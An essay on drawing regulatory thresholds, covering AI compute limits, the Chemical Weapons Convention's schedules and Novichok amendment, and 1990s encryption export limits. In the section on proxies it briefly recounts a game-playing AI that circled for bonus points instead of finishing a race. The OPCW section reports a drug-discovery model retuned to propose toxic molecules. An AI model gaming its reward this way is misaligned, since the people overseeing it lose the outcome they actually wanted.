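# Drawing regulatory lines around a technology with no natural boundary: chemical, encryption and biology rules, and thresholds for AI agreements

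## What has to be decided when a technology varies by degree

A regulatory threshold, such as a speed limit, is a stated value or condition at which a legal duty or ban begins. Thresholds are hardest to set when a technology goes from harmless to dangerous gradually, because nothing in the technology marks where the line should go. Governments have written rules for chemicals, encryption, laboratory biology and artificial intelligence (AI), all of which vary in this way.

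The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic such as a multiplication (European Commission, 2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, puts Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth over the threshold, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24, about a fifth under it. But when Epoch AI estimated training computation from test scores instead, Qwen's scores pointed to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. That method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the result does not show that Qwen is the stronger model, but it does mean that a regulator could not have used test scores to determine which side of the threshold Qwen was on.

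Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model crosses a training compute threshold, because many developers do not publish how much compute they used. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out.

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its answers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. The total depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) includes only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it, and leaves open whether a small model's total should include the work of a larger model that wrote its training data. Inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers, also takes a lot of computing (44% of OpenAI's, on one estimate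 cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*), but a limit on training compute doesn't cover it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a duty on the developer has to take effect before release. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, observes that such models are proliferating and that many firms now combine several models in one product, which makes it less clear who is responsible for what.

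### What a line can attach to

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced AI systems, divides the drafter's job into four decisions: what the law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. It calls the first particularly challenging. When a technology varies by degree, the drafter can define what is regulated in several ways.

A law can define what it covers by naming an item, such as a particular chemical or AI model. It can set a quantity, in kilograms or in FLOP, or a performance threshold, such as the number of operations a chip carries out per second. It can also require a test and regulate the item according to what the test shows it can do. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their intended purpose (its "general purpose criterion"), and a law can also apply only to certain actors, such as developers above a certain revenue.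 *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists further candidates for AI, including the number of users and the number of parameters.

Some of these options quickly prove impractical. When the EU's AI Office had to decide which models count as "general-purpose", it concluded that a precise list of required capabilities was not feasible. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the office instead used training compute and the model's modalities (the kinds of material it handles, such as text or images) as stand-ins for capability.

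### Rules, standards and proxies

A drafter could try to avoid the problem by writing "no dangerous models" and leaving the details to others. Legal theorists call such a provision a standard, as opposed to a rule. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as a command in which a determinate legal result follows from one or more triggering facts. A speed limit is a rule, so anyone who drives at 66 miles an hour where the limit is 65 has broken the law, however empty the road. "Drive safely" is a standard, and a court decides afterward whether a driver met it.

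Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as a question of when someone decides what the law requires. Rules usually take more work to write, because the lawmaker has to settle the details beforehand. Standards take more work to follow and apply, because each person has to guess what they require and each judge has to work it out again. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

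Standards can work well where courts are strong. The Sherman Act of 1890, the basis of American antitrust law, declares combinations in restraint of trade illegal, and judges have been working out what that means ever since. Rival governments seldom have a judge they both trust, so a treaty against "unreasonably dangerous" AI would leave each of them to judge its own compliance. An inspector can, at least in principle, check a count of FLOP, which is a strong reason for an AI agreement to contain rules, even clumsy ones.

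The clumsiness comes from proxies, which are measurable things that a rule uses in place of the danger it is meant to prevent, as a speed limit uses miles per hour in place of careless driving. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, illustrates the problem with legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a park. If the sole aim is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive because it also bans vehicles that don't burn diesel. If the aim is to stop loud music, the rule is under-inclusive because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. Whether the ban is a good proxy therefore depends on its purpose, which the text may not state.

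LawAI calls the failure of a proxy "governance misspecification", an idea it borrows from AI engineering. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that racing well would earn them. The program scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same bonuses repeatedly, without ever finishing the race. A legal rule is similarly misspecified when its effects, once officials have interpreted and enforced it, do not serve its purpose.

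One of the clearest cases is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then pursued a system that sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down on their target before they completed a circuit. An object that has not gone round the Earth once is not yet in orbit, so the system did not violate the treaty, although it let Soviet missiles approach in a way that American early-warning radar could not detect. The United States eventually extended its warning systems, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that covered "fractional orbital missiles" by name. For twelve years, the treaty's wording had allowed much of what the Americans thought it banned.

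Over-inclusive rules tend to come to light faster than under-inclusive ones, because the people wrongly caught complain. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the LawAI article that sets out these cases, describes a 2011 Nevada statute on driverless cars. The statute defined an "autonomous vehicle" as one that computers drove without active human intervention, and commentators soon noticed that this covered cars with automatic collision avoidance, already common in new models. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower definition. People who benefit from a loophole don't have the same incentive to report it, so drafters have reason to search harder for under-inclusion than for over-inclusion.

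Proxies also become less reliable with use, because people tailor their behavior to a number once it carries legal consequences. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulators usually replace a failing measure with a new one, but that they need a way to notice when their measures stop reflecting reality. LawAI proposes more modest remedies: using fewer proxies, stating the rule's purpose in its text to guide courts' interpretation, and periodically reviewing whether the rule still works. Its article acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses help, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

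### Lines that ban and lines that trigger

How much harm an error does depends on what happens when a model crosses the line. If the model becomes illegal, over-inclusion destroys something useful and gives its owner strong reason to fight or evade the rule. If the developer only has to file a report or admit an inspector, over-inclusion creates some paperwork and takes some of the inspectors' time. Under-inclusion is serious in both cases, because the missed model stays legal under a ban and goes unexamined under a reporting duty.

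Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose ten models exist, with training compute of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 6 in units of 10^25 FLOP, and the ones at 0.6, 0.9, 2 and 6 are dangerous. Suppose also that each dangerous model the rule misses does society 10 points of harm, while each harmless model it catches adds 1 point if the rule requires a report and 20 if it imposes a ban. Finally, assume that inspectors deal successfully with every dangerous model reported to them.

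| Duty or ban begins above (10^25 FLOP) | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Total cost, reporting line | Total cost, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 31 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 30 |

Raising the line exempts more harmless models, but also more dangerous ones. No line can catch every dangerous model and exempt every harmless one, because a harmless model at 4 is above a dangerous one at 0.6. Only a better proxy could separate them. The best line also depends on the consequence of crossing it. For the same models, it is 0.5 for a reporting requirement and 5 for a ban.

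That conclusion depends on how harmful a miss would be. If a missed model could cause a catastrophe and counted as 1,000 points instead of 10, the lowest line would be best for the ban as well. Much of the argument over where to put an AI threshold is about how much harm a missed model could do, and better measurement of FLOP will not settle that.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this when notifying the Commission, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers* explains, and the Commission can also designate models itself without relying on the presumption. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives it a similar role as an "initial filter" in regulation. People must still examine the models that the filter selects. *Trends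 in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and an inspectorate staffed for the lower figure would be badly understaffed for the higher one.

### Why "no gas" is easier to hold to than "some gas"

A line between rival states has to sort cases well, but each side must also expect the other to treat it as the limit. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) discussed the use of poison gas in the Second World War. The main belligerents in Europe had large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield, largely because of an understanding that they never negotiated during the war. Schelling doubted that they could have reached any other understanding. Both sides could understand "no gas" without explanation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against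 whom. Allowing gas only for defenders, or only against soldiers, might have been a sensible limit, but neither side could have been confident that the other had the same limit in mind.

Schelling proposed testing the idea by asking several people to each write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons without consulting one another. They would win a prize only if all the limits matched. He predicted that people who wrote something simple and all-or-nothing would find others who had written the same limit, while those who chose a maximum bomb size or a number of miles would find few or none. No size stands out from the sizes next to it. Game theorists call an option that does stand out a focal point.

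A focal point such as an all-or-nothing limit also makes a breach unmistakable, and after a breach both sides risk not finding another limit in time. If the limit is a number, the next number up is always nearly as good. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* (1966), reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling imagined a limit of ten nuclear weapons and asked why not eleven, or twenty, or a hundred.

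This argument applies most strongly to tacit bargains, and an AI agreement would presumably be negotiated. Schelling accepted that with enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. So a treaty can contain a number, but at first a party has no reason, apart from the signatures, to prefer that number to a slightly more convenient one.

An arbitrary line can acquire a reason through use. The thirty-eighth parallel matches no physical feature in Korea, but it was already on everybody's map, and Schelling thought it had become a powerful focus for a stalemate. In his account, a limit gets its authority from the parties' shared expectations rather than from the line itself. The figure of 10^25 FLOP already has a little of this quality. It is a round power of ten, European law uses it, and researchers count models against it, though other laws and proposals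 use other figures.

The parties can also weaken a convention. Schelling warned that governments would erode the special status of nuclear weapons if they acted as though they did not believe in it. A number that negotiators change every year is unlikely to gain any special status, but a proxy for a fast-moving technology goes out of date unless they update it. An all-or-nothing ban avoids much of this conflict if the drafters can find a sharp enough distinction in the technology to base it on.

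## Separating the ban from the inspection list: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has 193 member states, is an all-or-nothing ban of the kind Schelling thought rivals could keep. Its drafters based the ban on people's purposes because they had no sharp chemical distinction to use. Many poisons have ordinary uses, and many medicines can kill. The drafters then wrote a separate list of chemicals that determines what governments must declare and where inspectors go.

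### A ban without a list

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of where it comes from or how it is made. This definition covers nerve gas, but also pesticides, anaesthetics and many industrial chemicals.

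Article II treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The treaty permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

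Under the general purpose criterion, a newly invented poison is already illegal to hold as a weapon, without anyone having to amend the treaty or even know the molecule's structure. Most control lists, by contrast, don't cover an item until an official adds it.

But inspectors cannot observe intentions, and a government that has a poison can always say it is for research. Article II therefore accepts a permitted purpose only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of a nerve agent, but several hundred kilograms would be inconsistent with that purpose, whatever the staff said they intended. A purpose test for AI would need a similar check.

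Article II sets no numerical limit on quantities, so this half of the treaty is a standard rather than a rule, and it has the weakness of standards between rival states. The drafters reduced that weakness by tying the standard to things an outsider can see. Besides chemicals, the definition covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing these chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. Each counts "together or separately", so an empty gas shell is still a chemical weapon.

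### What the schedules do

The schedules are three lists in an annex to the treaty. They identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to an introductory note in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). A chemical's absence from the schedules is therefore no defence for someone who uses it as a poison.

The treaty's *Annex on Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the criteria for each schedule. Governments weigh these criteria, and a chemical does not have to meet every one. For Schedule 1, they consider whether anyone has developed, made, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, whether it poses a high risk for another reason, such as a structure close to that of a listed agent, and whether it has little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant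 risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that pose a risk or have been used as weapons, but that industry may make in large quantities.

The schedules sort chemicals by usefulness as well as by danger. Phosgene, a leading cause of gas deaths in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because the plastics industry needs large amounts of it. Putting it in Schedule 1 would have imposed the strictest controls on a huge amount of legitimate production.

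Quantity limits in the treaty's Verification Annex then determine which sites must report and which ones inspectors visit. The US site reproduces the relevant parts on its pages *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, *Schedule 2 Chemicals* and *Schedule 3 Chemicals*. The rules for unlisted chemicals are in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in Accordance with Article VI*.

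| Chemicals | A site must declare | Inspectors may make routine visits |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except by laboratories that make under 100 g a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | At every declared production facility |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals with an asterisk | Above 1 kg a year | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
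| Schedule 2, precursors | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes in total | Above 200 tonnes in total |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical | Above 200 tonnes of one chemical |

Schedule 2 limits apply to sites that produce, process or consume the chemicals. They cover the previous three calendar years and the next one, so a plant cannot drop out of the system by staying below the limit for a single year. Schedule 3 limits apply only to production, and cover only the previous year and the next.

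All of these figures are round, and for Schedule 2 the inspection limit is always ten times the declaration limit. The limits are arbitrary, since nothing about a chemical changes at 100 kg. This does little harm because the drafters kept numbers out of the definition of a weapon. A company that goes slightly over the line has to fill in a form, and one that stays slightly under is still subject to the ban.

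Schedule 1 is a partial exception. A country may not hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year, for any purpose. It must make most of them at a single small facility, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, and further sites may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The permitted purposes for Schedule 1 chemicals do not include industry or farming. Adding a chemical to Schedule 1 therefore makes some previously legal uses illegal, as well as subjecting the chemical to inspection, which helps explain why governments argue over additions.

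The limits for unlisted chemicals guard against an incomplete list. Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine occur in many of the agents in Schedule 1, and a plant that handles them in bulk may have equipment that could make a weapon, even if it has never made a listed chemical. Because the presence of these elements is a crude proxy that covers a great many innocent factories, the treaty places only a light burden on them. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites therefore receives at most eight inspections. One with 1,000 sites reaches the limit of 20, so inspectors see at most 2% of them in a year. Inspectors choose sites partly at random and mainly check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there.

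The treaty's history also supports the point that over-inclusion is noticed sooner than under-inclusion. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that medical laboratories use in minute amounts for diagnosis, is in Schedule 1, and countries originally had to give 30 days' notice before sending any of it abroad. The treaty text published by OPCW records an amendment, effective from 31 October 1999, which lets countries send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use and give notice at the time of transfer. This change came two and a half years after the treaty took effect, while the schedules' most serious omission lasted for twenty-three years.

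### How one entry covers thousands of molecules

Some entries in Schedule 1 name individual substances, such as ricin or each of nine sulfur mustards. Others describe a family. The first entry, which includes the nerve agents sarin and soman, specifies a fixed core with two places where the molecule can vary. One can hold any of four small carbon groups, and the other any carbon chain of up to ten atoms, with or without rings. Every combination counts as listed unless the schedule expressly exempts it.

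The first entry alone covers 3,516 molecules, ignoring rings and mirror-image forms. There are 879 ways to build a chain of ten or fewer carbons, and each can be combined with any of the four small groups. Few of these molecules can ever have been made. Governments do not have to test each one, because the criteria for Schedule 1 allow a chemical to be listed if its structure is closely related to that of others on the schedule and it can be expected to have comparable properties.

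The schedule includes no reason for stopping at ten carbons. A molecule with eleven carbons in the chain has the same core, and there is no chemical boundary between the two. Raising the limit would not solve the problem. There are 1,238 chains of exactly eleven carbons, more than all the shorter ones combined, so each increase would add more molecules than the entry already covered and leave a larger group just outside it. Without a limit, the entry would have no end, and companies would have to check ever more remote compounds against it.

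Ten has nevertheless become the customary figure, and governments used it again when they wrote new family entries in 2019. As with the thirty-eighth parallel, a familiar number is easier to agree on than a better one that somebody must defend. The separate ban makes this tolerable, because an eleven-carbon molecule made to poison people is still a chemical weapon under Article II. The treaty loses only advance notice because of the cut-off.

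### The Novichok amendment

Novichok is a loose name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, report that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the schedules, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to advertise a new class of weapon to others who might build one. Any public list has this drawback, because adding a weapon means describing it. The general purpose criterion covered Novichoks from the start without mentioning them.

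Russia has consistently denied researching or producing Novichok nerve agents. In 2009 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published what he said were their structures. According to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 and found nothing that could confirm such accounts. Published structures contradicted one another. In 2018 the advisers still had no verifiable data on toxicity, treatment or detection.

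On 4 March that year, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The poison also injured his daughter and two police officers. At the end of June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess tried the scent from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same Novichok, and died nine days later. Britain accused Russia, which denied the charge.

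The first suggestion of amending the schedules came on 4 April 2018, when Guatemala asked the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing committee of member states, whether the attack might call for it. Two weeks later, Russia suggested that the organisation's Director-General draft an amendment. But only a member state can formally propose one, and Kelle observes that those calling for action had not fully appreciated this. Six months passed before a member state proposed an amendment.

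In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding two large families of Novichoks, nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union, to the inspection list. Russia responded on 30 November by proposing five groups. The first two were narrower versions of the same families, the third was one further Novichok, and the fourth was a set of carbamates, which are unrelated nerve agents that the United States had once studied as weapons. The fifth consisted of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks.

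The Executive Council approved the joint proposal on 14 January 2019, while Russia stood aside. On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because OPCW staff had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The treaty allows 90 days for objections to such decisions. On 9 April Russia formally objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package. Under the treaty, both proposals then went to the annual conference of all member states.

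Russia dropped the fifth group in September, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Because the criteria were written down, the other governments had a technical reason to refuse one part of the package, and Russia could drop that part to save the rest. The amendment was the first change to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997. It took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the formal notice to member states and 27 months after Salisbury. The treaty's two waiting periods account for about nine of those months.

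A known starting date also gives a country time to dismantle facilities it would otherwise have to declare. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members did not have to declare a Novichok facility if they had dismantled it before the amendment took effect in June 2020. According to former Soviet weapons scientists, a research institute at Shikhany had developed the agents from the 1970s. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the site. If it finished before the amendment took effect, it did not have to declare a Novichok facility there.

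On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from poisoning with a chemical they did not cover. Germany, where doctors treated him, asked the OPCW for help. OPCW (2020) reported that his samples contained a chemical resembling a nerve agent, which shared structural features with two of the new entries but was not in any schedule. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) identified it as a Novichok that the amendment had left out.

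Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of such gaps in April 2020, before the poisoning. One of the four new entries names only a single compound from a family, and the amendment omits a related family that Mirzayanov had described. Costanzi and Koblentz urged governments to list both families in full. That would have left fewer gaps in the schedule, but it would have required repeating a procedure that had just taken more than a year and a half from the first formal proposal.

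The purpose ban applied throughout. Nine days after the Salisbury attack, Britain could tell the Executive Council that it was chemical weapons use, without having to show that the agent was on a list. OPCW inspectors could take samples, and independent laboratories could confirm the chemical's identity. After the Navalny poisoning, the OPCW's head stated that poisoning any individual with a nerve agent counts as using chemical weapons, as The Moscow Times' *Chemical Arms Watchdog Voices 'Grave Concern' Over Navalny Case* (2020) reported.

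The purpose ban could not provide routine oversight. Until June 2020, no laboratory had to declare Novichoks as Schedule 1 chemicals, and no rule required inspections of places that made them for research or protective work. The OPCW added data on the newly listed chemicals to its reference database, which laboratories use to compare samples, only after that. Kelle concludes that no list will adequately implement a general prohibition, and recommends that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

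The schedules had a gap for 23 years, but the drafters had made the ban independent of them, so the gap weakened monitoring and left the law intact. That was a real achievement. The ban still did not protect Sturgess, and the penalties after Salisbury came from governments acting outside the treaty. They expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

### Cases that strain the purpose test

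The general purpose criterion is easy to apply to nerve agents because they have almost no innocent use. It is harder to apply to chlorine, because waterworks and factories use it by the tonne and a stockpile by itself is not evidence of a weapons programme. Chlorine is in none of the schedules, and because it is an element rather than an organic compound, it also falls outside the declarations for unlisted organic chemicals.

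In January 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The Syrian government of the time denied using chemical weapons. Dropping chlorine on people's homes is clearly illegal under the convention because it serves no permitted purpose, but it took almost five years to establish the evidence. Checking "types and quantities" could not have given a warning, because chlorine is an ordinary chemical and the quantity was small by industrial standards, so the purpose test for a chemical this common can mostly be applied only after people have died.

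Even that required the OPCW to set up a fact-finding mission for Syria and later a team to identify those responsible. Kelle lists both among recent inventions that members have yet to build into the organisation's regular work. The drafters of 1993 had provided amply for reading the forms that a list requires, but a ban based on purpose also needs people with the authority to investigate individual cases.

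The treaty classes tear gas as a riot control agent, which Article II defines as any unscheduled chemical whose irritating or disabling effects on people start rapidly and disappear shortly after exposure ends. Police may use such agents for riot control, but Article I forbids their use as a method of warfare. This ban follows Schelling's logic, since soldiers can recognise a limit of "no gas" in war without measuring anything. The limit is less clear where soldiers do police work or where police fight an armed group.

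The widest loophole was the permitted purpose of "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The word "including" suggests that the police may have other lawful uses for toxic chemicals, but the treaty does not say what they are. In 2002 Russian forces used an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system to end a siege in a Moscow theatre. The US State Department put the number of dead hostages at 129, in a statement carried by the news site LatestLY. The department also expressed concern that some countries were using the law-enforcement exception to hide work on weapons.

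One remedy would have been to read the exception as narrowly as possible. According to slides by Dando (2020), the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that police should use no toxic chemicals as weapons except riot control agents. In December 2021, member states voted 85 to 10 for a more limited restriction, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which treats the aerosolised use of these chemicals as inconsistent with law enforcement.

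The decision rests on a finding by the OPCW's scientific advisers that the margin between incapacitating people with these chemicals and killing them could be very low. Fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, is considered safe under medical control, as OPCW (2021) explained in announcing the vote, because doctors can adjust the dose for each patient. In a cloud, someone near the source breathes in far more than someone across the room, and people differ in how much they can tolerate. The police also need the drug to work quickly, which leaves no time to raise the dose gradually. The advisers also found that these chemicals are not riot control agents, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation.

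Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to the news agency TASS that the decision did not identify the chemicals it was supposed to ban, and that about 10,000 substances fitted the description, many of them used in farming and medicine. That number does not make the decision too broad, because it restricts only one way of using the chemicals for one purpose and expressly leaves other permitted purposes alone. A hospital that stocks fentanyl is unaffected. Shulgin's complaint is stronger as a point about clarity, since there is no list a police force can check to see whether a particular compound "acts primarily" on the central nervous system.

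The decision is also weaker in form than in wording, because members adopted it as an understanding of the existing text rather than as an amendment. They also adopted it over open opposition, whereas they had changed Schedule 1 by consensus. Shulgin predicted that it would have no political or practical consequences. Still, for the 85 governments that voted in favour, it settled one important case under a phrase that had been disputed for two decades. Members also asked the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the evidence, because the understanding reflects the science of 2021.

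### New molecules and artificial intelligence

In March 2026 a group of 15 experts, working under the OPCW's scientific advisers, published its findings on AI. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses lists only briefly, but it states that current controls do not cover thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons that may be as lethal. AI models can search through these chemicals systematically.

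The group cites an experiment in which researchers altered the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxicity. The model then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. These were only computer predictions, and making an actual weapon has historically required practical experience, specialised equipment and hard-to-get materials. The group thinks AI planning tools and automated laboratories now lower some of those barriers, particularly the need for experience.

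The schedules have trouble keeping up with new chemicals. Member states took more than a year and a half to turn a formal proposal into four new entries, and the next poisoning involved a chemical those entries didn't cover. Entries that cover a whole family of chemicals help, because one entry can include thousands of molecules that nobody has made yet. But each family still has limits, and software that can propose tens of thousands of candidates will propose some that fall outside them.

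The experts recommend that the OPCW explore using the same kind of software to map the chemicals similar to known agents and predict how toxic, stable and detectable each would be. Models can also predict a molecule's spectrum, the pattern laboratories use to identify it, without anyone synthesising it. If such predictions had existed for Novichoks in 2018, the scientific advisers could have compared them with the conflicting published structures. The OPCW could also prepare its laboratories for a chemical without first publishing it on a list, which would avoid part of the dilemma that kept Novichoks out of the original schedules.

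Monitoring would have to change as well. The treaty's quantity limits apply to factories and their output, and traditional monitoring tracks purchases of chemicals and equipment. The group warns that such monitoring may miss part of the activity when a user can design a molecule with one company's software and have a remote automated laboratory run the experiments. It recommends that the OPCW work with governments on a list of warning signs, including unusual patterns of queries to chemical-design services. Like the quantity limits, these signs would be proxies, but less precise ones, because a curious student and a poisoner may type similar questions.

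The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as the group acknowledges, so it would depend on software companies and national authorities to act on such signs. None of the group's sixteen recommendations would add a chemical to the schedules or change Article II, which already covers any molecule designed with AI if someone makes it for use as a poison.

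## Choosing a number: export limits on encryption keys

The quantity limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly determine who has to fill in a form. In the 1990s, the United States used a limit on the length of encryption keys to decide which software its companies could freely sell abroad.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and US law classed it as a munition. By the 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted it too, but American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. The government compromised by letting companies export weak encryption while restricting exports of strong encryption, which meant it had to define the line between the two.

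### What a key's length measures

If a cipher (a method of scrambling messages) has no hidden flaw, an outsider can read a message only by trying keys until one works. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possibilities. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion. The 16 extra bits mean that trying every key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in a day would need about 179 years to try every 56-bit key.

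Key length is exact and easy to check, which makes it an attractive proxy. But the protection it gives also depends on the price and speed of the attacker's equipment. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated what attackers with different budgets could do at late-1995 prices. Their average search times below assume the fastest equipment they considered for each budget.

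| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Large company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
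| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The seven-author paper recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and 90 bits for new systems. The longer keys allowed for computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months, which would offset the protection from about 14 bits over 20 years. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that opposed the export limits, supported the meeting that led to the paper, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

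Blaze and colleagues also pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. An online shop has as much use for a long key as a spy does, so the government could not use key length to tell them apart, whereas the quantity of a nerve agent can indicate its purpose.

### Where 40, 56 and 64 came from

Before 1983, every export of encryption needed an individual licence from the State Department. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if they used either of two named ciphers with 40-bit keys. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, could not find a "specific analytical basis" for the figure and said it was most likely the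 product of political compromises. Longer keys were still legal to export with case-by-case approval, which banks and US-controlled companies generally received.

The 56-bit figure came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 to protect its unclassified data. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recommended changes to the design, and the National Research Council notes that the cut to 56 bits clearly weakened the cipher. By the 1990s, DES was the cipher everyone in the field knew, which gave 56 some of the prominence that Schelling saw in the thirty-eighth parallel. The council recommended making 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the limit periodically as technology improved.

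Vice President Al Gore announced a conditional 56-bit limit in October 1996. According to *Encryption*, a Commerce Department report on the controls, companies could export 56-bit products until 1 January 1999 if they submitted a plan to develop "key recovery", which lets the authorities obtain a key or the unscrambled data when the law allows it. After one review, companies could export products that already had key recovery, whatever their key length. The government was using the limit to bargain for key recovery, since it cared less about key length if it had another way to read the data. In September 1998, under pressure from industry and civil-liberties groups, it announced that companies could export 56-bit products without such a plan.

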